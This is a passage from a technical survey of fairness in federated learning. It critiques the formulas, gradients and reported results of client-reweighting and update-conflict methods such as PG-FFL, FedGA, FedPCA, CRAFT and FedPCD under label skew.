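where $\bar a$ is mean accuracy and *G* is the Gini coefficient of the accuracies. Training makes weights that led to high rewards more likely. This avoids having to differentiate accuracy, which changes in jumps as predictions switch from wrong to right.

The reward can be higher for a model that is much less accurate at every client. Suppose one model has accuracies of 86.4% and 73.6% at two clients, and another has 61.2% and 58.8%. With *n*² in the denominator, as in the paper's formula, the Gini coefficients are 0.04 and 0.01, and the rewards are 2.58 and 2.76. The logarithm causes this. At the same mean accuracy, halving the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the reward as much as halving it from 0.2 to 0.1, even though it reduces the accuracy gap by only a tenth as much.

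The printed algorithm cannot run as written because it updates the policy using the current round's weights before calculating them. A working version would have to match each reward with the previous round's weights. The paper is also unclear about which model the accuracies describe. According to the text, clients test the global model before training, but the algorithm lists the test after local training. If the clients test their trained copies, the reward partly measures how well each copy fits its client's own data.

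Sun and colleagues tested PG-FFL on CIFAR-10 with five clients that all took part in every round. The average differences in the table are 2 × mean × Gini, assuming the *n*(*n* − 1) version of the Gini coefficient.

| Split | FedAvg: accuracy | Gini | Average difference, points | PG-FFL: accuracy | Gini | Average difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 67.5% | 0.098 | 13.2 | 68.3% | 0.042 | 5.7 |
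| Overlapping classes | 61.2% | 0.102 | 12.5 | 66.5% | 0.049 | 6.5 |
| Separate classes | 45.4% | 0.161 | 14.6 | 48.8% | 0.053 | 5.2 |

When clients held separate classes, the Gini coefficient fell by two-thirds and mean accuracy rose by 3.4 points, so the clients did not become more equal just because the better-served ones lost accuracy. If the paper used the *n*² version of the coefficient only for its own method, as its three-client results may suggest, the value to compare with FedAvg's would be 0.066 instead of 0.053, which is still far lower.

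The IID results cast doubt on the size of the effect. Clients with IID data should differ very little under a shared model, yet PG-FFL cut their average difference from 13.2 to 5.7 points. Whatever caused that drop could also account for some of the improvement under skew. The paper does not report how much the results vary across random seeds.

Combining PG-FFL with FedProx gave similar results, except that mean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.9% with IID data. Sun and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to the fairness part of the reward. They also found that PG-FFL worked less well when fewer clients took part in each round, and suggest this is because clients that sit out can't get updated weights in time. Another likely reason is that the reward then depends partly on which clients the server happened to draw.

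### The gradient of the Gini coefficient

FedGini, from 2023, adds a penalty on the Gini coefficient of the clients' losses to the training objective. To see which clients such a penalty favours, sort the *K* losses from lowest to highest, let *k* be a client's rank and let *S* be the sum of the losses. From the sorting formula given earlier,

$$G = \frac{\sum_k (2k-K-1)\,F_{(k)}}{K S}$$

A client's loss appears in both the numerator and the total *S*. As long as the ranks stay the same, the quotient rule gives

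$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial F_{(k)}} = \frac{2k-K-1}{K S} - \frac{G}{S}$$

The first part is negative for clients below the median and positive for those above it. The second part is negative for everyone, because raising any client's loss increases the total in the formula's denominator. At least half of the clients therefore get a negative value, so the penalty pushes their losses up.

If the objective is the mean loss plus β times the Gini coefficient, client *k*'s weight is 1/*K* plus β times this derivative. The next table compares these weights at β = 1, as shares of their total, with the weights in the FedGini paper, which are *k*(*k* − 1). It uses the four losses from before, for which *S* = 3 and *G* = 0.333.

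| Loss | Rank *k* | Derivative of *G* | Share of weight, correct gradient | Share of weight, *k*(*k* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.361 | −20% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | −0.194 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.028 | 40% | 30% |
| 1.50 | 4 | 0.139 | 70% | 60% |

With the correct gradient, the best-served client's weight becomes negative once β exceeds 0.69. Training then pushes that client's loss up, which can also happen with EAGLE. Penalizing the average difference between losses, without dividing by *S*, would remove the part of the gradient that pushes every client's loss up, but a strong penalty could still give well-served clients negative weights.

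The printed weights are never negative, but they are not the gradient of the Gini coefficient. They grow with the square of the rank, while the true gradient grows linearly, and they don't depend on the sizes of the losses. With 100 clients, the 10 with the highest losses would get 27% of the weight whether their losses were ten times the others' or 1% higher. The weights help badly served clients only if rank 1 is the lowest loss. With the opposite order, they would favour the clients that the model already serves best.

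### When to start

Both FedGini and FedGA begin with ordinary averaging and change the weights later. Liu bases the explanation for this delay on Geyer and colleagues' account of training. Early on, the clients' updates are large and similar because every client starts from the same random model. Later, the updates become smaller and their directions start to differ. In the early rounds, a high loss mostly means that the model has not learned much yet, so it is a poor guide to which clients need more weight.

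FedGini waits until the global model's updates settle. It measures their size by squaring the average change in each parameter and taking the mean over all parameters. Liu proposes tracking the Gini coefficient instead, because it fell along with update size when FedAvg was trained on a synthetic dataset. One dataset is weak evidence, and under strong label skew the coefficient may keep changing as classes appear and disappear between rounds.

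As Liu writes the rule, FedGini starts the intervention when the latest average update size minus the previous round's average is below a small threshold. This difference is negative while updates are shrinking, so with a positive threshold the intervention would start almost at once, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose. FedGA's rule sensibly subtracts the later value from the earlier one. It takes the average Gini coefficient over an earlier window of rounds, subtracts the average over the latest window, and intervenes if the fall is below the threshold.

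FedGA's printed algorithm has a different mistake. When the condition holds, it calculates the new weights but still averages the clients using their shares of the data, so it gives the same result as FedAvg. The text describes the new weights as affecting the average, so this is probably a slip, but anyone reimplementing the method has to correct it.

Liu tested the delay by comparing FedGA with a version that changes the weights from the first round. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the delay raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients from 34.7% ± 5.4 to 38.9% ± 3.4 over five seeds. The standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points if the runs are unpaired, so the gain could be due to chance. The worst tenth also did 0.1 to 2.2 points better with the delay on three synthetic datasets. The consistent direction makes a small benefit plausible.

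Liu also tested the delay on Office-Caltech-10, a set of photographs from four sources that differ in appearance but not in class mix. With the ResNet-18 network, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.075 to 0.067 even though accuracy for the worst-served client also fell slightly, from 58.8% to 58.4%. Accuracy for the best-served client fell from 77.6% to 75.3%, and the other two clients improved.

FedGA's rule is also much faster to calculate than FedGini's. For ResNet-18, it takes about 6 microseconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for FedGini's. The difference hardly matters, because local training takes far longer than either.

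### FedGA's weights

FedGA sets client *i*'s weight from its validation accuracy $a_i$, using its share of the clients' total error:

$$u_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1-a_i}{\sum_j (1-a_j)}$$

Suppose four clients have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and λ is 5.

| Accuracy | Error | Share of error, *s* | $e^{5s}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 1.52 | 7.8% |
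| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 2.30 | 11.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.250 | 3.49 | 17.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 12.18 | 62.5% |

Liu proves that the best-served client always gets less than an equal share of the weight and the worst-served client more. But the effect of a fixed λ shrinks as the number of clients grows, because each client's share of the total error gets smaller. With ten clients at each of these accuracies, the ten at 0.4 together get 28.2% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting. Each of the worst-served clients gets 1.2 times the weight of a best-served client, instead of 8 times. Keeping the same effect would require λ = 50.

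Liu tried values of λ from 1 to 10. On most datasets, the Gini coefficient first fell and then rose as λ increased, so raising λ too far made accuracies less equal. The best value will not carry over to a federation with a different number of clients per round, because each error is divided by the total error. Dividing by the mean error instead would remove this dependence.

The weights also depend only on the ratios between error rates. Accuracies of 99%, 98%, 97% and 94% would give the same weights as those in the table, although the largest gap is 5 points instead of 50. FedGA therefore uses the Gini coefficient of accuracies to determine when to reweight clients, but computes the weights from relative differences in error rates.

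### FedGA's results

Liu compared FedGA with eight other methods over five random seeds. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with a ResNet-18 trained for 600 rounds, the worst-served tenth of clients had 38.9% ± 3.4 accuracy with FedGA and 30.6% ± 2.2 with FedAvg. The difference of 8.2 points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation between clients was 11.5 points with FedGA and 14.5 with FedAvg. FedGA's Gini coefficient was 0.109, 0.028 lower than FedAvg's. These values imply that mean accuracy was close to 60% for both methods, so FedGA narrowed the gap between clients without lowering accuracy overall.

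FedGA's lead over other fairness methods is much less certain. The standard deviation between clients was 11.54 ± 1.48 points with FedGA, 12.17 ± 1.48 with FedFV, which adjusts conflicting client updates, and 12.18 ± 0.79 with FedGini. The difference between FedGA and FedFV is smaller than its standard error, so these runs don't show which of the two has the smaller deviation. Liu labels the Gini column "Best Gini". If that means the lowest value reached during training, it favours methods whose results fluctuate a lot.

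It is also unclear how much of the gain over FedAvg comes from favouring clients with low accuracy. FedGA with λ = 0 gives every client equal weight, while FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, which can vary widely at α = 0.1. The experiments do not include a run with λ = 0, which would separate the effect of equal weighting from that of the fairness rule.

On one of the synthetic datasets, FedAvg had a mean accuracy of 64.5% and an accuracy of 0% for the worst tenth of clients. q-FedAvg with *q* = 0.2 reached 81.0% and 32.7%, and FedGA reached 84.0% and 43.1%. With a *q* of 0.2, a client with ten times the loss gets only 1.6 times the weight, so most of q-FedAvg's improvement over FedAvg probably came from another difference between them. The most likely one is that q-FedAvg drops the weighting by client size. A fair test of any reweighting method should therefore include plain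 averaging with equal weights.

### Clients with wrong labels

The main objection to all these methods is that a client may have a high loss because its labels are wrong. If nine of ten equally large clients have a loss of 0.5 and the tenth has a loss of 4 because many of its labels are wrong, q-FFL gives the tenth client 47% of the weight at *q* = 1 and 88% at *q* = 2. Using validation accuracy has the same weakness, because each client checks predictions against its own labels.

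Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FedPCA*. They split CIFAR-10 over 50 clients and added noise to the images of 10% of them to represent clients with rare data. Some of the other clients had wrong labels. They then tested the global model on clean and on noisy images, always with correct labels. The table gives results for the setting in which 40% of clients had 80% of their labels wrong. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs and the last five rounds of each.

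| Method | Type | Worse of the two test sets | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Standard | 59.0 ± 5.1 | 71.4 ± 4.1 |
| q-FedAvg | Fair | 64.9 ± 3.3 | 74.9 ± 2.9 |
| FedCE | Fair | 48.2 ± 14.4 | 58.7 ± 13.4 |
| FedISM | Fair | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 80.7 ± 1.0 |
| FedISM with FedNoRo | Fair and robust | 76.2 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 0.5 |
| FedPCA | Fair and robust | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 85.2 ± 0.2 |

The damage depends on the method. FedCE did far worse than FedAvg, and so did an unrelated 2023 method also called FedGA. But q-FedAvg did somewhat better than FedAvg on both measures, and on a set of brain scans it was at most 0.2 points worse on the harder test set. Mislabelled clients are a danger to reweighting, but these results don't support Wu and colleagues' general claim that fair methods do worse than FedAvg.

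Tracking the weights directly on the brain scans showed that a fair method gave extra weight to mislabelled clients as well as to those with rare data. The two groups can't be distinguished by loss alone. Adding a method for handling wrong labels reduced the weight of both, so the clients with rare data lost much of their protection.

FedPCA adds a second measurement that does not use the labels. It groups the features the model extracts from a client's images into clusters, one per class, and measures how far apart the clusters are. Well-separated clusters suggest that the model can handle the images. When a client's loss is high, poorly separated clusters therefore point to difficult data, and well-separated clusters point to wrong labels.

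In each round, the server sorts clients into three groups by these two measurements. It either leaves out the clients it identifies as mislabelled or has them train only on images the model classifies with high confidence, using the predicted class as the label. Each remaining client's weight is its number of examples multiplied by $D_k^{-q}$, where

$$D_k = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_j n_{kj}\,\lVert \bar\mu_k - \tilde\mu_{kj}\rVert^2$$

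Here $n_{kj}$ is the number of the client's examples in cluster *j*, $\tilde\mu_{kj}$ is the centre of that cluster, and $\bar\mu_k$ is the mean of all the client's features. A low $D_k$ means the classes are hard to separate, so the client gets more weight.

FedPCA was the most accurate method in the study on all three image datasets. On the harder test set, its accuracy was up to about 22 points higher than FedAvg's. Part of the gain may come from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that FedPCA uses and plain FedAvg does not.

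This formula would have problems under label skew. The experiment used noisy images as the rare data and split the classes at random. A client with a single class may have only one cluster, whose centre is the mean of all its features, so $D_k$ is zero and the weight is infinite. $D_k$ also grows with the number of examples. With *q* = 3, the value used for CIFAR-10, a client with twice as much of the same data gets a quarter of the weight. The method would need a correction for class mix and size to be reliable under label skew.

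EAGLE compares each client's loss with the loss it can reach alone, which gives some protection against wrong labels. A client with randomly flipped labels will have a high loss on held-out data even when it trains alone, so the gap between its two losses stays small. This does not work if the wrong labels follow a pattern that the client's own model can learn, such as when two class names are swapped.

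### Fairness regularisers

Instead of setting weights directly, a method can add a penalty for inequality to the objective, as FedGini does. Kharaghani and colleagues compared two such penalties. FairLoss penalises the variance of the clients' losses:

$$\min_w\; \bar F(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2K}\sum_k \big(F_k(w)-\bar F(w)\big)^2$$

where $\bar F$ is the average loss. This is reweighting in another form, since its gradient multiplies each client's usual weight by $1+\lambda(F_k-\bar F)$. EAGLE's multiplier has the same form, with gaps in place of losses.

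q-FFL with *q* = 1 is closely related. For clients of equal size, its objective is half the mean of the squared losses, which equals half the squared mean plus half the variance:

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k F_k^2 = \frac{1}{2}\bar F^2 + \frac{1}{2K}\sum_k \big(F_k-\bar F\big)^2$$

Kharaghani and colleagues derive a similar relation for expected losses. They also show that neither penalty is expected to move the solution when the data are IID, because the clients have no real differences.

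The other penalty, FairGrad, uses the variance of the clients' gradients instead of their losses. It pushes the model towards parameters where all clients' gradients are similar, whether or not their losses are equal. The ordinary version compares each client's gradient with the previous round's average. An exact version, FairGrad\*, uses the current average and needs an extra exchange with the server.

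The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. Each cell shows mean accuracy in per cent, followed by the variance across clients in the paper's units.

| Method | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.3 / 1.16 | 84.9 / 1.50 | 69.4 / 0.75 |
| q-FFL | 90.1 / 1.14 | 84.6 / 1.52 | 70.4 / 0.65 |
| FairLoss | 90.4 / 1.14 | 84.7 / 1.51 | 69.7 / 0.74 |
| FairGrad | 92.2 / 0.73 | 86.7 / 1.11 | 72.6 / 0.62 |
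| FairGrad\* | 90.6 / 1.12 | 84.8 / 1.55 | 69.5 / 0.75 |

The methods that act on the loss hardly differed from FedAvg, apart from q-FFL at α = 0.5. FairGrad lowered the variance by 37%, 26% and 17% as the skew weakened, and raised mean accuracy by two to three points.

FairGrad\* follows the same objective as FairGrad more exactly, but it brought almost no benefit on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its variance was lower than FairGrad's at all three levels of skew. If the objective were what made accuracy more even across clients, FairGrad\* should do at least as well as FairGrad on both datasets, so differences in tuning or step size may explain some of the gains. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FairGrad raised mean accuracy by 0.6 to 3.0 points, but its variance was never lower than FedAvg's.

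FedAvg's accuracy rises from 69% to 90% as the skew gets stronger, which a single global model would be unlikely to achieve. The clients may have tested their locally trained copies, which do well on data with few classes. The paper also uses the best epoch of each run and does not report worst-10% accuracy. FairGrad's lower variance on CIFAR-10 is promising, but it does not show that the global model serves the worst-served clients any better.

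## Resolving conflicts between client updates

Some clients' updates may point against the average update, whatever weights the server uses. Moving the model along the average then raises those clients' losses. Several methods therefore correct the direction of the update, with or without changing the weights too.

Let $g_k$ be client *k*'s update, the change that local training makes to the parameters. Two updates conflict if their dot product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. If a client takes one local gradient step of size $\eta$ and the server then changes the model by $d$, the client's loss changes by about $-g_k\cdot d/\eta$. The client's loss therefore increases if $g_k\cdot d$ is negative, at least for small steps.

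Label skew produces such conflicts. Suppose one client has only cats, another has only ships, and an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. By the earlier formula for the output layer, the first client pushes the cat weights up by 0.9 units and every other class's weights down by 0.1. The second does the same for ships. If their images have similar features, the dot product of the two updates is proportional to 2 × 0.9 × (−0.1) + 8 × 0.1² = −0.10. Conflicts also occur in other layers. *Towards Layer-Wise Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) counted the conflicting pairs of clients in each layer under FedAvg and found that the number did not increase steadily from the input to the output.

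Averaging conflicting updates can still lower the average loss, so conflict alone does not make averaging wrong. Wang, Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to conflicts between updates of very different lengths, because the longest updates dominate the average. Clients with more data often take more local steps and so send longer updates.

### An example with three clients

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and three equally large clients, A, B and C, send the updates (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each update has length 1, and C's conflicts with the other two. The average update is (0.387, 0.293). Its dot product with C's update is −0.133, so plain averaging makes the model worse for C.

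One remedy is to project away the conflicts before averaging. Removing the part of A that points against C gives A + 0.8C = (0.36, 0.48), and doing the same for B gives (0.48, 0.64). Removing the part of C that points against A gives (0, 0.6). The average is now (0.28, 0.573).

A constrained update instead scales the ordinary average to length 1, then changes it as little as possible until its dot product with each client's update is at least 0.1. The scaled average is (0.797, 0.604), which has a dot product of −0.275 with C. Adding 0.375 times C raises this to 0.1 and gives (0.497, 0.829). The result also meets the requirement for A and B.

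A third possibility is the shortest weighted average of the three updates, which is half of A plus half of C. The table scales all four results to the length of the plain average. The columns for A, B and C give the dot products, so a higher value means faster progress for that client.

| Update | A | B | C | Turn from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.387 | 0.453 | −0.133 | 0° |
| Projected | 0.213 | 0.327 | 0.091 | 27° |
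| Constrained, at least 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.356 | 0.050 | 22° |
| Shortest weighted average | 0.153 | 0.276 | 0.153 | 34° |

All three corrections help C at the expense of slower progress for A and B.

### FedFV, FedMGDA+ and FedLF

FedFV, the 2021 method of Wang, Fan and colleagues, uses projection. Whenever $g_k\cdot g_j<0$, the server replaces client *k*'s update with

$$g_k - \frac{g_k\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

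A later projection can partly undo an earlier one, so the server resolves conflicts with the highest-loss clients last. It can also leave those clients' own updates unchanged.

Projecting every client's update to remove conflicts can hurt the client it is meant to help. In a test with three Fashion-MNIST clients, each with one class, accuracy on shirts, the worst-served class, was 64.3% with FedAvg and 61.1% when FedFV projected every update. It reached 77.9% when two of the three clients kept their original updates, and mean accuracy stayed at about 80%.

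FedFV also stores the latest updates of clients that are absent from the current round. On CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients per round, accuracy for the worst-performing 5% of clients was 19.8% ± 6.6 with FedAvg, 28.3% ± 2.0 with FedFV without memory, and 32.2% ± 2.1 with FedFV with a ten-round memory. The 12.4-point gain over FedAvg with memory is about four times its standard error over five seeds. The survey *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021) warns that stored updates may be out of date. FedFV's convergence proofs assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

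The shortest weighted average comes from Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*. Their server scales each update to length 1, giving $\hat g_k$, and chooses weights $\lambda_k$ that solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\lVert\sum_k \lambda_k \hat g_k\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1$$

Unless the result is zero, it has a positive dot product with every update, so a small enough step lowers the loss of every client in the current round, though not necessarily of other clients. *AdaFed* (2024), which presents a later method of the same kind, describes this positive alignment as a necessary condition for all the losses to fall. If the result is zero, no direction helps every client at once, a state called Pareto stationarity. A parameter ε limits how far the weights can move from a preset weighting, in exchange for better average performance.

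*FedLF* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to each layer separately. It adds an objective that pushes the clients' losses towards equality, and it includes stored updates from recently absent clients.

### CRAFT

Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, published in May, keep the update close to the direction of the previous round's global update. Let $\hat g$ be that previous update scaled to length 1, let the rows of the matrix $U$ be the current clients' updates, also scaled to length 1, and let $\rho$ list the clients' shares of the data in this round. CRAFT solves

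$$\min_g \tfrac12\lVert g-\hat g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ug=\rho$$

The constraint fixes the new update's component along each client's direction. A client with 10% of the round's data gets a component of exactly 0.1. Since every share is positive, an update that meets the constraints conflicts with none of the participating clients. The solution is

$$g=\hat g+U^{\dagger}(\rho-U\hat g)$$

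where $U^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest correction that meets the targets. The server does this separately for each layer, joins the results and adds them to the model, multiplied by a step size.

CRAFT cannot always meet its targets exactly. In the two-parameter example, each client's component would have to be 1/3. Meeting this target for both A and B requires changing the second parameter by 0.048, but meeting it for both A and C requires changing it by 1. In such cases, CRAFT uses the closest fit. Real networks have far more parameters than a round has clients, so exact solutions usually exist.

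CRAFT needs no extra communication, but the server's computation grows as $dm^2+Qm^3$ for *m* clients, *d* parameters and *Q* layers, compared with $dm$ for averaging. The server must also hold all *m* updates at once, whereas FedAvg can add them up as they arrive. For 100 clients and a billion-parameter model, the updates take up 400 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. The server also has to see each client's update, which rules out secure aggregation, a privacy protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

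The main theorem shows that the average squared gradient of the global objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over *T* rounds, apart from an error caused by multiple local steps. It assumes that the constraints can be met, that each client's gradients are bounded, and that every client takes part in every round and trains on all its data at each step. The experiments, however, used only 1% to 10% of clients per round. The theorem does not guarantee any particular client a lower loss or higher accuracy, and its bound gets weaker as the smallest client's share of the data shrinks.

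#### CRAFT's results for individual clients

The table gives accuracies in per cent and standard deviations across clients in percentage points. FedAvgM is FedAvg with momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and the CIFAR data were split at α = 0.1. The ResNet-20 and FEMNIST experiments had 1,000 clients and the CNN experiment had 100.

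| Dataset and network | Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, small network | FedAvg | 57.0 | 13.6 | 30.5 |
| FEMNIST, small network | FedAvgM | 65.5 | 12.5 | 40.8 |
| FEMNIST, small network | CRAFT | 70.6 | 11.5 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | FedAvg | 35.6 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | FedLF | 50.1 | 20.8 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CRAFT | 80.6 | 15.9 | 47.9 |
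| CIFAR-10, CNN | FedAvg | 63.6 | 16.7 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | FedAvgM | 66.2 | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | CRAFT | 72.2 | 11.6 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | FedAvg | 12.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | FedAvgM | 21.3 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | CRAFT | 39.8 | 15.4 | 13.7 |

The paper mostly describes these gains in relative terms. The worst tenth's 221.5% improvement over FedLF on CIFAR-10 is a rise in accuracy from 14.9% to 47.9%, and the 16.2% improvement over FedAvgM on FEMNIST is a rise from 40.8% to 47.4%. CRAFT had the largest spread of all methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-20, mainly because most of the others left many clients with accuracy close to zero.

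The very large gains with ResNet-20 probably have little to do with label skew. With much milder skew, at α = 1, FedAvg still reached only 39.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.2% for CRAFT. Each client had about 50 or 60 images, so FedAvg made only two or three small local steps per round and may have needed more rounds. CRAFT starts from a reference of length 1 in each layer, so its steps don't shrink when the clients' updates are short.

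These clients also had only 10 to 12 test images each on average. At 80.6% accuracy, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 11 to 13 points, a large part of the measured 15.9. With the CNN and 100 clients, test sets were about ten times larger. In that setting, CRAFT's mean accuracy was 6 points higher than FedAvgM's, but the worst tenth of its clients did no better than FedAvgM's worst tenth.

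Wang, Liu and Thuerey repeated only the CNN experiments, with three seeds. CRAFT had the highest mean accuracy with every seed, so this advantage appears larger than the variation between seeds. They do not report this variation for the worst tenth, or for ResNet-20 at all.

FedFV and FedLF ran without their memory of absent clients in most of these comparisons. The benchmark published with FedPCD suggests that this put them at a serious disadvantage.

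### FedPCD

FedPCD, published in October 2026, keeps FedAvg's update unless it makes too little progress for some client. It adapts *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026), an earlier method by two of the same researchers for training with one main objective and several secondary ones. Let $\hat g_0$ be FedAvg's update scaled to length 1. Irshaid and colleagues choose the direction $d$ that solves

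$$\min_d \tfrac12\lVert d-\hat g_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat g_k\cdot d\ge\tau\ \text{ for every client } k$$

This is the constrained update in the three-client example, with τ = 0.1. The server then scales $d$ to the length of FedAvg's update and applies it.

The main difference from CRAFT is the inequality, which lets a direction stay as it is when it already gives a client more than the required progress. CRAFT would reduce that progress to the exact target. Irshaid and colleagues prove that, for the same starting direction and targets, the inequalities never need a larger correction than CRAFT's equalities.

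The parameter τ sets the minimum progress for each client. When τ is very small, the server does little more than remove conflicts. As τ grows, the starting direction matters less, and the result approaches FedMGDA+'s direction. In the three-client example, the two directions coincide once τ reaches about 0.32. The benchmark used values from 0.005 to 0.1.

#### The memory of absent clients

With five clients per round, the constraints would protect only those five. FedPCD therefore stores each client's latest update for up to ten rounds and adds a constraint for each stored update. The starting direction still comes only from the current clients. If the server picks participants at random from 100 clients, the constraints protect about 43 clients at 5% participation and 69 at 10%.

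This memory, which is used to prevent conflicts with recently seen clients, accounts for nearly all of FedPCD's benefit. In a test on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01 and 10% participation, removing it lowered the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients from 58.0% to 29.7%, about the same as FedAvg's 29.9%. Keeping the memory but removing the minimum progress requirement, by setting τ to zero, lowered it only to 57.6%.

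The memory also increases the server's storage and computation. Storing 69 updates for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, takes about 3 gigabytes. In a phone application with 1,000 clients per round, the server would have to store almost 11,000 updates and satisfy as many constraints. Irshaid and colleagues give no running times for the server, and acknowledge that the memory is incompatible with secure aggregation.

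#### What the guarantee covers

FedPCD's convergence theorem gives a faster rate than CRAFT's, with the average squared gradient shrinking in proportion to $1/T$. The theorem assumes full client participation, local training on all the data at each step, and no memory, so it does not cover the benchmark, where only 5% or 10% of clients took part.

The theorem also assumes that every round has a direction that satisfies all the constraints, and that its alignment with every client stays above a fixed positive level. Two exactly opposite updates make this impossible, and the printed algorithm has no fallback for such a round. If the assumptions always hold, every client's gradient approaches zero, but clients with incompatible data may have no model at which all their gradients are zero. Even when a suitable direction exists, too long a step along it can still raise a client's loss, and a lower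 loss does not guarantee higher accuracy.

### The FedPCD benchmark

Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They split each dataset over 100 clients at α = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with 5% or 10% of clients training per round, which gives 18 settings. They averaged the results over five seeds and gave FedFV and FedLF a ten-round memory too.

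FedPCD had the highest mean accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest worst-10% accuracy in 17. Its lead was largest on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01 and 5% participation, where its best mean accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 65.6% for FedLF and 48.1% for FedAvg. Its worst-10% accuracy in that setting was 52.9%, compared with 38.6% for FedLF and 18.7% for FedAvg. The table shows two settings with 10% participation.

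| Setting | Method | Mean, % | Standard deviation, points | Worst tenth, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | FedAvg | 57.5 | 15.9 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | CRAFT | 73.7 | 11.9 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | FedLF | 74.6 | 8.9 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | FedPCD | 74.8 | 8.9 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | FedAvg | 16.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | FedLF | 20.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
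| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | CRAFT | 28.7 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | FedPCD | 32.5 | 7.3 | 20.7 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy varied more between clients with FedPCD than with the other methods. It improved for the worst tenth of clients as well as for the best. At α = 0.01, however, the worst tenth stayed below 8% accuracy with every method.

FedPCD was outperformed on worst-10% accuracy in only one setting, Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.01 and 10% participation, where FedLF reached 65.73% and FedPCD 63.22%. FedLF also had the smaller spread, but FedPCD's best mean accuracy was slightly higher (87.87% against 87.00%).

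The count of 17 out of 18 favors FedPCD because the paper reports FedPCD's results for six values of τ and counts the best one in each setting, while the other methods use one configuration per dataset. With τ fixed at 0.02, the value in the paper's main plots, FedPCD has the highest worst-10% accuracy in 15 settings, and FedLF does better in the other three.

FedPCD also trains faster. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01, it reached FedAvg's final mean accuracy by round 110 of 500. Some of its lead for clients with low accuracy may therefore arise because FedAvg needed more rounds of training.

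The paper plots the variation between seeds but doesn't report the numbers, so readers can't calculate standard errors. The lead over FedAvg at strong skew is almost certainly real, because it is 28 to 34 points for the worst tenth, several times the seed variation in FedFV's similar CIFAR-10 experiment. The 14-point lead over FedLF at 5% participation is probably real too. At 10% participation, the 1.1-point lead over FedLF on CIFAR-10 and the 2.5-point deficit on Fashion-MNIST could both be due to chance. The runs are paired by seed, so publishing the differences for each seed would show whether either result is consistent.

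## Correcting the class bias that label skew causes

Under label skew, a client gets low accuracy when much of its data belongs to classes with low recall. Correcting the model's bias against those classes is a more direct way to raise their recall than reweighting clients or resolving conflicts between them.

Suppose a model has 99% recall on cats and 50% on ships. A client whose data is 90% cats and 10% ships gets 94.1% accuracy, and one with the opposite mix gets 54.9%. If a correction brings both recalls to 90%, both clients get 90% accuracy, which is a loss of 4.1 points for the first and a gain of 35.1 for the second.

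### Calibrating the loss on each client

FedLC, the method proposed in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, changes only the loss that clients use in local training. The ordinary loss rewards a model for favouring a client's common classes. FedLC subtracts a handicap from each class's score before calculating the loss, with a larger handicap for rarer classes. If $f_c$ is the score for class *c* and $n_c$ is the client's number of examples of it, the loss on an example of class *y* is

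$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{f_y-\tau n_y^{-1/4}}}{\sum_c e^{f_c-\tau n_c^{-1/4}}}$$

where τ sets the strength. To get a low loss on a rare class despite the handicap, the model has to give that class a higher score. The handicap does not apply at test time, so the rare class keeps its higher score. The paper's own formula omits the true class from the sum, which would let the loss fall without limit, so the version above includes it.

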